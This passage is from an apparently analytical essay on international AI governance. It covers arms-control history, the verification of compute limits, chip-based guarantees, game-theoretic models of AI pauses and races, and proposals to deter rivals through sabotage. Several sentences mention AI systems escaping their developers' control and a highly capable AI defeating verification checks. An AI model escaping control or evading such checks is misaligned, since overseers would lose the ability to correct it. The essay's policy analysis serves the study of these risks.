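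The clearest comparison is between the Biological Weapons Convention and the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, since both involved Washington and Moscow and neither had inspections. The Soviet government secretly broke the convention because it wanted biological weapons, but it withdrew thousands of tactical warheads because it wanted them under its control. This suggests that a state's own interest in keeping a limit matters more than trust. Some evidence of such interests was available beforehand, such as the strain on Japan's budget and the unrest around the Soviet depots, although it is easy to find one in hindsight for any state that kept its word. Interests can also change, as Japan's had by 1934 and Germany's by 1939.

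When a rival has little to gain from cheating, it may still cheat, but the damage is limited. The United States completely misjudged Soviet interest in biological weapons, but its nuclear forces still deterred an attack. A similar mistake under the Baruch Plan might have left the United States facing the only atomic power. Low gains discourage cheating only if the rival also believes they are low, and the Americans of 1972 seem to have relied on their own estimate.

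*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Most of these cases fit that finding. States could replace biological weapons with nuclear ones, and nuclear artillery with long-range missiles, but they had no substitute for the atomic bomb in 1946. The Washington Treaty fits less well because many admirals still saw battleships as the core of a fleet, but they could turn to cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers, and the treaty let them keep many of their battleships. An AI system that outperformed people at nearly everything would have no obvious substitute.

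Six cases cannot prove much, particularly since governments tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also lists large differences between nuclear weapons and AI, including the speed of AI progress and the role of private companies. It finds that researchers use the nuclear record mainly for concepts and warnings, which do not require the two technologies to be identical.

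The naval treaties and the Baruch Plan suggest that hidden violations matter less under a limit that leaves both sides with powerful weapons than under a total ban. If the United States and China capped their AI systems but each kept very capable ones, a slightly better hidden system might matter as little as an overweight cruiser. A ban on all superintelligence would be more like the Baruch Plan, because a single hidden system could be decisive. A cap would lose its advantage over a ban if an intelligence explosion turned a small hidden lead into a large one.

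## How far can checking what a rival does replace knowing what it intends?

The failure of past arms limits did less damage when the other side still had time to respond. This suggests that a state has less need to know what its rival wants if it would notice cheating early and could respond.

Monitoring can deter secret cheating by making it more likely to fail. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 50 to a state, an open race 20 and a successful breakout 80. If the rival catches the breakout in time, the race resumes. When monitors catch half of all breakouts, cheating is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 50 on average, no more than keeping the agreement. A state bent on domination might value a successful breakout at 320, and monitors would have to catch nine in ten to deter it. A government whose monitors caught that many could sign without knowing which kind of state it faced. If they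 caught only six in ten, they would deter the first state but not the second, and the government would have to guess its rival's intentions.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if monitoring is good enough and has no side effects, a deal is possible however tempting cheating is, even if the response would be slow. In their model, state B may arm and state A watches. If A detects cheating as soon as it starts, A is no worse off than without a deal, because B would have armed anyway and A would have responded just as slowly. Until then, both save the cost of an arms race. This assumes that the deal has not weakened A. A country that had paused its own AI programme and lost its engineers to other work would be in a weaker position to respond than if it had made no deal.

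### Inspectors can learn too much

If monitoring were enough, rivals would often agree to limit arms, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or which officers are unhappy. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that its rival would rather use what it has learned to attack. If deterrence requires inspectors to catch 70 percent of violations, and the inspected state can safely allow only enough access to catch 50 percent, no deal is possible, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

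Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts knew that Iraq had hidden such programmes before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, and the United States invaded in 2003. American suspicions about Iraq's aims had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

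Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

The trade-off is mildest where inspectors can visit a few distinctive sites that hold no other secrets. It is worse when the activity is small or easy to disguise, or when a government keeps many secrets. By this reasoning, inspections would threaten China more than the United States, though American data centres also hold commercial secrets and are used for military work.

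AI looks poorly suited to this kind of checking because civilian and military systems are so hard to tell apart. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about the rest of a country's military, but inspectors of an AI system might see its algorithms, training data and how its owner planned to use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

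One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run such systems on separate hardware and networks, and require the same of any country that wants military AI technology. Policy has created such a distinction before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still launched from above ground.

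Such a cartel might make it easier to limit particular weapons later, but a state that wanted to hide a military system could leave out the watermark. The plan also offers little protection against a secret attempt to build superintelligence on ordinary commercial chips. Vaynman and Volpe are less worried about that because they expect the major powers to reach AI milestones at nearly the same time.

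The dead-zone argument is strongest against rules about what AI is used for. A limit on training compute applies to both civilian and military work, so inspectors do not need to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialised factories. That is hard to reconcile with the supply of advanced chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory.

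### What could monitors check?

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), monitors have to confirm that the work a developer declares is what the developer says it is, and that nobody is doing large-scale work they have not declared. The paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and describes six methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

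| Method | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a record of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common, but a state may not trust a chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
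| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips are doing | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Nearly ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but some people lie well |
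| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Needs no consent, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

To check a training run, inspectors could ask the developer to declare which program and data it used, then repeat part of the run on computers they trust and see whether the results match. They could also compare the total work declared with the total implied by power readings. This second test would catch a developer that reported most of its work honestly and left out the rest, but only if the missing work exceeded the meters' margin of error. If the meters were accurate to within 5 percent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000.

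Simpler inspections could start sooner than checks that rely on chip features or external devices. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors at declared data centres could check chip serial numbers, activity logs, total computing power and signs of tampering. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every technical obstacle they identified for chip features and external devices, but they expect determined cheats to be able to get around both until engineers have done much more research and testing.

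The technical methods appeal partly because they might ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show one party that another was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The initiative's report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), explores five families of possible agreements. Ben Harack, its lead author, argued in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make such verification possible without exposing the secrets of states or firms, though for now this is a claim about what engineers could build.

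Hidden sites are harder to check than declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner were actively hiding it. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

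A hidden site matters more when the limit on training compute is low. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If each chip manages about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days and 10<sup>25</sup> in about a month, but would need eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. A site with 100,000 chips would reach 10<sup>27</sup> in less than ten months. High limits are therefore much easier to enforce. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous system, so a limit high enough to enforce may soon allow dangerous systems to be trained legally.

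*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends that monitors track chips instead of looking for buildings. This is fairly practical for new chips, because few factories make them. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. They also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

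Counting a rival's chips would not reveal whether it had found a better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including ways to find covert projects, but ranks them only by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Scher and Thiergart add that it may be very difficult to build checks that could withstand a highly capable AI working for the other side. Monitoring that is adequate at the start of an agreement might therefore become inadequate as AI becomes more capable.

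### Chips that enforce the rules

Some engineers want to build the rules into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that each carry a small extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could confirm what the chip had done or restrict what it does in future, for example by preventing it from joining a training run above an agreed size.

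Each side would have to believe that the other had not built in a secret weakness. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards in this way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each side could make its own processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched, so a cheat would have to compromise both.

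Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The chance would be over 99 percent with 5,000 devices, but only 1 percent with ten. Random testing is therefore useful against a secret training programme, which needs many chips, but much less useful against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a finished AI system.

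If hardware only reports violations, governments must still decide how to respond, so an agreement with verification but no enforcement may be unstable. The usual response to cheating would be to start racing again, which both sides signed the agreement to avoid. A government that thinks its rival would rather tolerate a violation than return to a race won't be deterred by the prospect of being caught. Chips that blocked forbidden programs would not depend on a government's willingness to retaliate. But whoever controlled the rules might be able to restrict a rival's chips, and a government might consider that worse than the cheating. Older chips without the extra processor could not block programs this way, so monitors would still have to find them.

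### How long would a pause hold?

Detection helps only while there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this time would shrink during a pause in AI development even if neither side cheated. The paper is a single-author preprint dated November 2026. Its numbers are illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

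The project's proposal, Plan A, is the kind of agreement that Gan wants to test. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train systems only in audited clusters.

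Gan considers a leader that stops while its follower is six months behind. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project the assumption that the follower then needs 12 months to catch up, and works backwards to estimate how much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. The follower slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to copy. If copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, and u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops, then catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months. For this to be twice the original lead, u has to be about 3.9, which means that copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader stops.

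In a mutual pause both sides stop improving their systems, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep installing chips, and in Gan's example each side's compute doubles every six months. Since quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, research would double in speed every year. The later a secret programme starts, therefore, the less time it needs to catch up. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started in month 24.

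Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter such a programme. Gan values cooperation at 2.5 for each country, a race at 1.0 and an unanswered breakout at 3.2, based on the chance of catastrophe, the cost of development and the value of controlling the outcome. For cooperation, Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a value of 1 for survival and 2 for half the control, and a development cost of 0.2, which gives 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than cooperation, but getting caught reduces its value by 2.2, to that of a race. Monitors therefore need about a 32 percent chance (0.7/2.2) of catching a breakout before the follower draws level.

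If monitors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of detecting it within w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. This chance is 32 percent when m × w is about 0.383, so if they have 12 months, m must be about 0.032. If they have less time, m must be higher to give the same chance.

Countries will also pay for monitoring only if it costs no more than they gain by cooperating instead of racing. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 times the monitoring rate, and cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. At that rate, monitors need 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months to have a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation, a period Gan calls the critical window. If the follower could catch up any faster, at least one country would prefer racing to paying for enough monitoring.

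| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls to the critical window of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but both countries would find them too expensive. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and cooperation would hold for as long as Gan's game applies, which is through month 31.8. From then on, the 36-month pause assumed in the example would end before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no deal.

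The dates depend heavily on the inputs. If the leader needed a month to restart after catching a violation, cooperation would last only until month 14.8. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrank as compute grew, the limit could fall to month 12.4. A follower that had as much compute as the leader and did not rely on copying would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, too soon for any deal at the original monitoring cost. Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any of these limits, but they do not apply to it directly because Gan's pause begins with less capable systems.

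The dates are less certain than the general point, which is that two countries can keep to a pause perfectly and still have less time each month to respond to a breakout, because their growing stock of chips would make one faster. Limiting the production of new chips would address the cause. Gan also finds that if both countries did the same amount of safety research and verified it, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5.

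Intentions still matter in this model, through the value each country puts on control. At the lowest detection rate that deters, 68 percent of breakouts would succeed if a country tried them anyway. If the follower valued control five times as much as Gan assumes while the leader's values stayed the same, Gan's formulas would require a 62 percent chance of detection and a window of more than 17 months, so no deal would be possible even at the start. If monitoring cost half as much, a deal would last just under a year. Cheaper monitoring would make it less dangerous for the leader not to know the follower's aims.

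The leader's threat to restart also has to be believable. In the main example it is, because the leader gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. But in the AI Futures Project's much more dangerous scenario, a race from the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout in the first six months. The threat becomes believable only after safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This supports the argument that verification alone may not be enough, and suggests that the problem is worst where people most fear losing control of AI.

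### Does more information always help?

Inspectors who check a pause would also learn how far ahead each side was, and that knowledge can be harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build a dangerous AI system, in which teams can go faster by taking less care. In the model, the danger increased as the teams learned more about their own and each other's capabilities.

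Disclosing how far along a rival is could make a close race more reckless and a lopsided one safer. A developer that learns its rival is one month behind can spend at most a month on safety tests if it wants to finish first. If the rival is a year behind, the leader can spend most of a year on them. A developer that does not know the gap might choose something in between.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to this question in 2024. According to Gan, they compared the safety choices states make under different information about national capabilities, and asked how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. Decisiveness should matter in the simple case too, because a developer that would still do well in second place has less reason to skip its tests when it learns the race is close. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model have no agreement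 to keep, so the result is a warning about publishing capabilities rather than an argument against inspections to verify a pause.

A state that shares its technology and is open about its progress may calm its rivals, but it also tends to make them better able to attack, as Karl Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. It might be safest for monitors to report only whether each side is keeping the agreement, but Gan's model suggests that this would not be enough, because each side also needs to know how much compute the other has to judge how much time it would have to respond.

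Even a simple report of a violation could be wrong. Gan's model and Coe and Vaynman's both assume that monitors never raise a false alarm. Suppose instead that the monthly chance of an alarm is 3.2 percent if the rival is cheating, about the rate Gan's example needs at the start, and 1 percent if it is not. An honest rival would have a 30 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm over a three-year pause. After an alarm, an official who had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the rival was cheating should raise that estimate to 26 percent, and one who had started at 50 percent should raise it to 76 percent. The first might ask for another inspection while the second wanted to restart the race. They would still be disagreeing about the rival's intentions, which monitoring was supposed to make less important.

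## What could AI rivals offer each other, and what are the alternatives to a deal?

Monitoring can protect an agreement only if both sides have something to gain from keeping it. If Beijing learned that an American company would very probably deploy a superintelligent system within two years, it could accept this, reach an agreement with Washington before the deployment, or try to stop the company through threats and force.

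Great powers sometimes accept a rival's gain. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to keep it from getting the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a major war. But a government that expects to lose its independence may well choose coercion, which can escalate from sanctions to sabotage and air strikes. In response to Iran's nuclear programme, the United States and its allies imposed sanctions, a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites. Unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

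Coercion and agreement can also work together. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. An agreement reached before an AI system is deployed would have to settle how the developer proves that it can control the system and what it will use the system for. Rivals could probably agree on medical research and clean energy. They would find it harder to agree on physics research, which could lead to new weapons, or even on disaster prevention if it required monitoring other countries.

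### What could each side offer?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three strategies for averting an attack on a country's AI projects. The country can protect them so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward its rival so that leaving the projects alone looks better than attacking. Rewards might include openness about its progress or a share of its technology. The table lists these and other things AI rivals could offer each other.

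| Offer | Value to the receiver | Can the giver reverse it, and can anyone check it? | Does it strengthen a hostile rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of accidents and stolen systems | Time to protect its own networks | Nothing to reverse; a missing warning may come to light only later | Little, unless the warning reveals a weakness |
| Safety research | Fewer accidents | Irreversible, but the receiver can test the results | Somewhat, since a controllable system is more useful |
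| Chips | More computing power | The seller can stop deliveries but not recall chips; both can count them | Yes |
| Remote use of chips or AI systems | Their benefits without ownership | The owner can end it within hours and see how much the rival uses | Less than ownership |
| The complete files of an AI system | Immediate equality with the giver | Irreversible | Yes, more than any other offer |
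| A share of the income from AI | Money, and a reason to accept second place | The giver can stop paying; the receiver may not know the true profits | Gradually, since money buys chips |
| A guarantee of sovereignty | Safety from domination, if the giver keeps its word | Easy to break; nobody can check it in advance | No |
| A guarantee of its nuclear deterrent | Safety even if it falls behind | Missile defences are visible, but software for finding submarines is not | It preserves a strength the rival already has |
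| Matched limits on development | A slower rival and more time for safety work | Either side can resume; monitors can check large sites best | Only if it cheats |

Warnings and safety research are the easiest things to offer, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control could harm both countries. But a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better weapon, so rivals might start by exchanging tests that detect dangerous behaviour.

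Chips are a more valuable and more dangerous concession. Supporters of selling them to China argue that sales pay for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, which gives Washington something to withhold later. Opponents reply that the same chips can train a rival's next system. Both arguments have some merit, but Washington can withhold only future deliveries, and its leverage shrinks as China's stock grows. If American companies sold 100,000 chips a year and Washington stopped the sales after three years, China would still have 300,000.

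Renting out chips in American data centres would avoid this problem, because the owner could cut off access at once. Beijing would value rented access less for the same reason, and would be unlikely to run secret work on American machines. If Washington allows chip sales for purely commercial reasons, it can no longer trade them for a limit or an inspection.

A share of the leader's income from AI would ease the fear that the country in second place will get nothing. But the leader could stop paying once it was strong enough, so the other country would want something harder to withdraw, such as data centres on its own soil or a deposit in escrow.

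A guarantee of sovereignty has the same weakness, but a guarantee of a nuclear deterrent can be backed by more than a promise. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1990 to prioritise nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, and that Chinese strategists also think stability depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. Washington could limit its missile defences and accept Chinese measures that make a disarming strike harder, such as more mobile launchers. China would then have less to fear from an American lead in AI, but it might also feel safer pressuring Taiwan, which gives American allies a reason to object.

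### Small steps and short deadlines

Suppose Washington is considering concessions that would leave it 100 units worse off if Beijing gave nothing back, and it sees a 30 percent chance of that happening. If Washington makes them all at once, its average loss from cheating is 30. If it makes them in ten equal steps and stops when Beijing fails to reciprocate, the average loss is 3. Beijing might instead reciprocate nine times and cheat on the tenth, but Washington would by then have received nine concessions in return. The concessions that a cheat could exploit most should therefore come late, and no step should be so valuable that a rival would give up the whole exchange for it.

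The drawback is that a series of steps takes time. If governments need four months to negotiate, carry out and check each step, ten steps take more than three years. With two years until deployment, they would complete only six. They could save time by negotiating the whole sequence in advance and tying each step to an event both sides can observe, such as the first training run above a certain size. If each step took two months, all ten would take 20 months.

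Some of the most important concessions, such as the files of an AI system, cannot be split up. Half a pause may be worth little if the work that continues is enough to finish a dangerous system. Small steps are therefore most useful early, when governments can still recover from a mistake, and those that put them off may have only large steps left.

### When would both sides prefer restraint?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. People who think a race is inevitable often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

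In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects restraint does better by holding back (10 instead of 2), and a state that expects a race does better by racing (1 instead of 0). If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p. Restraint is better if p is above 1/9, so with these payoffs it could be the better choice even if monitoring is far from perfect.

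They assign so little value to a successful race because the assumptions that justify racing also make it dangerous. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But then the rival has the usual motive for preventive war. The developer would also have to control a system stronger than any army, probably after very rapid progress that left little time for testing. Even if it succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own country's democracy. If the rival can steal the results by spying, the lead disappears, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

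This is a good argument against assuming that the winner will be safe, but the one-in-nine threshold is too optimistic. It assumes that a state loses little by holding back while its rival races, scoring 0 instead of the 1 it would get by racing too. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, being left behind could be a disaster. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, a state would have to be 72 percent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back.

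Katzke and Futerman give another example that supports the same conclusion. Suppose the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build the system. It would hold back only if something, such as inspections, lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

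RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes account of what states earn from their investments on the way to superintelligence, according to Roussel and colleagues, whose own model is described below. A country that pauses gives up this income even if superintelligence would never have arrived. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation can become possible once a model includes shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

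### What would make a moratorium stable?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must look to two self-interested states before both would pause. In their model, a state that pauses takes every precaution and causes no catastrophe. A state that races is more likely to finish first, but if it wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of escaping control, a figure informed by surveys of AI researchers. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, so a state for which C is 0 considers it no worse than losing the race.

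The table gives results from their formulas. An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its own choice alone. In all but the last row, luck plays a moderate part in who wins.

| Situation | A mutual race is stable if C is below | A mutual pause is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 2.16 | 0.76 |
| Evenly matched, safe loser gets 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
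| One state has an 80% chance of winning, winner takes all | 0.27 | 1.81 |
| Evenly matched, winner takes all, luck matters less | 8.86 | 1.59 |

In the first row, a race is the only stable outcome if C is below 0.76, and a pause is the only one if C is above 2.16. Between these values both outcomes are stable, so the game is a trust dilemma and diplomacy could determine which one occurs. Giving the loser a share of the benefits lowers both thresholds, which is a reason to offer a share, provided the loser believes it will receive it.

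A large lead affects the two states differently. The leader will probably win anyway, so it gains little by taking risks, but the laggard has little chance unless it takes them. If C is between 0.27 and 1.81, the leader pauses and the laggard races. An American lead might therefore make Washington more willing to pause but Beijing harder to persuade to join. In the last row, the extra speed from racing is more likely to decide the winner, so both states are harder to restrain.

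The model leaves out a good deal, since the states choose only once and both put the same value on a catastrophe. One state always wins in the end, so a pause only delays the contest, and the model does not test a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, but much of their evidence is statements by researchers and polls of Americans, which reveal little about what Chinese leaders fear. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely.

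### What happened in simulated races?

Role-playing games can show what people do when they have to make such choices under pressure. In the basic version of *Intelligence Rising*, four teams represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides what AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can also keep some of its moves secret. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted a total of almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included experts in AI or its governance.

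International agreements came up often in the games, as did challenges to their strength. In most games, companies developed AI faster than governments could handle the consequences, and governments tended to react to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Katzke and Futerman report that players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. According to the passage they quote, a state in that position would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty already protected its autonomy. This is a reason to negotiate guarantees of sovereignty well before either side is close to superintelligence.

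The games are better at revealing problems planners may have overlooked than at estimating how likely those problems are. The three people who ran the games had also designed them, and they decided whether an advanced system turned out to be safe. They then helped write the paper, and completed record forms were available for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and none of them faced the risk of losing a real country.

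### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance might first spy on it, then secretly disrupt its training runs, and as a last resort attack its data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff, but that relied on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while here a state would act before its rival had superintelligence.

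The proposal has an advantage when intentions are unknown, because a state does not need to learn what its rival would do with superintelligence if it can stop the rival from getting it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this is already possible because the largest data centres are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have weak security and the supply of chips is easy to disrupt. They also want rivals to agree on inspections, explain which acts would lead to which responses, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they alarm others.

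Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. Washington might mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and it might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a system that had needed far less computing power than its American competitors. Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow. And a state that watches a rival closely enough to judge its progress can also steal its methods.

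Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race dangerous, with or without their policy, and that inspections would improve the information rivals have. They suggest treating AI systems that carry out AI research with no human involvement as a warning sign. They say most projections have superintelligence following months or years after that point, which would leave time to respond. They also think deterrence can work without an exact threshold, since nobody has taken down the US power grid even though the United States has never defined precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

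This answers the claim that deterrence is impossible without exact thresholds, but it does not show that the policy makes errors less dangerous. A false alarm can do more harm when a government has prepared to attack on warning. Developers also tend to automate research one task at a time, so there may be no clear day when the last human left the process.

Another objection is that sabotage may not deter. If a state loses only its AI project when others sabotage it, it ends up no worse off than if it had stopped, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage would stop nine attempts in ten. Trying is then worth 10 on average, and sabotage has to impose an extra loss of more than 11 to make stopping the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that protecting itself while refusing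 to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. But a state that feared an attack would also protect its data centres, so rivals who treated this as proof of hostility could set off the spiral of punishment and fear that Jervis described.

### Pressure, protection and keeping a lead

A government can press a rival to cooperate without threatening to punish it. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, suggests pushing the rival towards an arrangement that would benefit both sides. Advanced AI would design and build defences so strong that neither side could conquer the other, and checks would show that the weapons were defensive. To bring this about, one government could warn the other that a race might destroy them both. It could also publish detailed evidence that the defences would work, hoping to win over officials inside the rival's government.

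Drexler values mutual security at 95 for each side, domination at 100 for the winner and being dominated at −100. If a race gives each side an even chance of dominating or being dominated, its expected value is 0. A state would do slightly better by breaking the deal if nobody could catch it, but even a 6 percent chance of getting caught and returning to the race would deter it. A state that valued domination at 200 would be much harder to deter, because monitors would have to catch at least 70 percent of attempts. The larger difficulty is that the defences needed for mutual security do not exist yet. Drexler thinks that a rival that understands mutual security is feasible but still rejects it may have hostile aims. However, a rival might also reject it simply because it doubts that the technology will work.

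In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Mazarr opposes threatening sabotage and proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. Under his proposal, each side would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI and protect its networks, power supplies and data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race.

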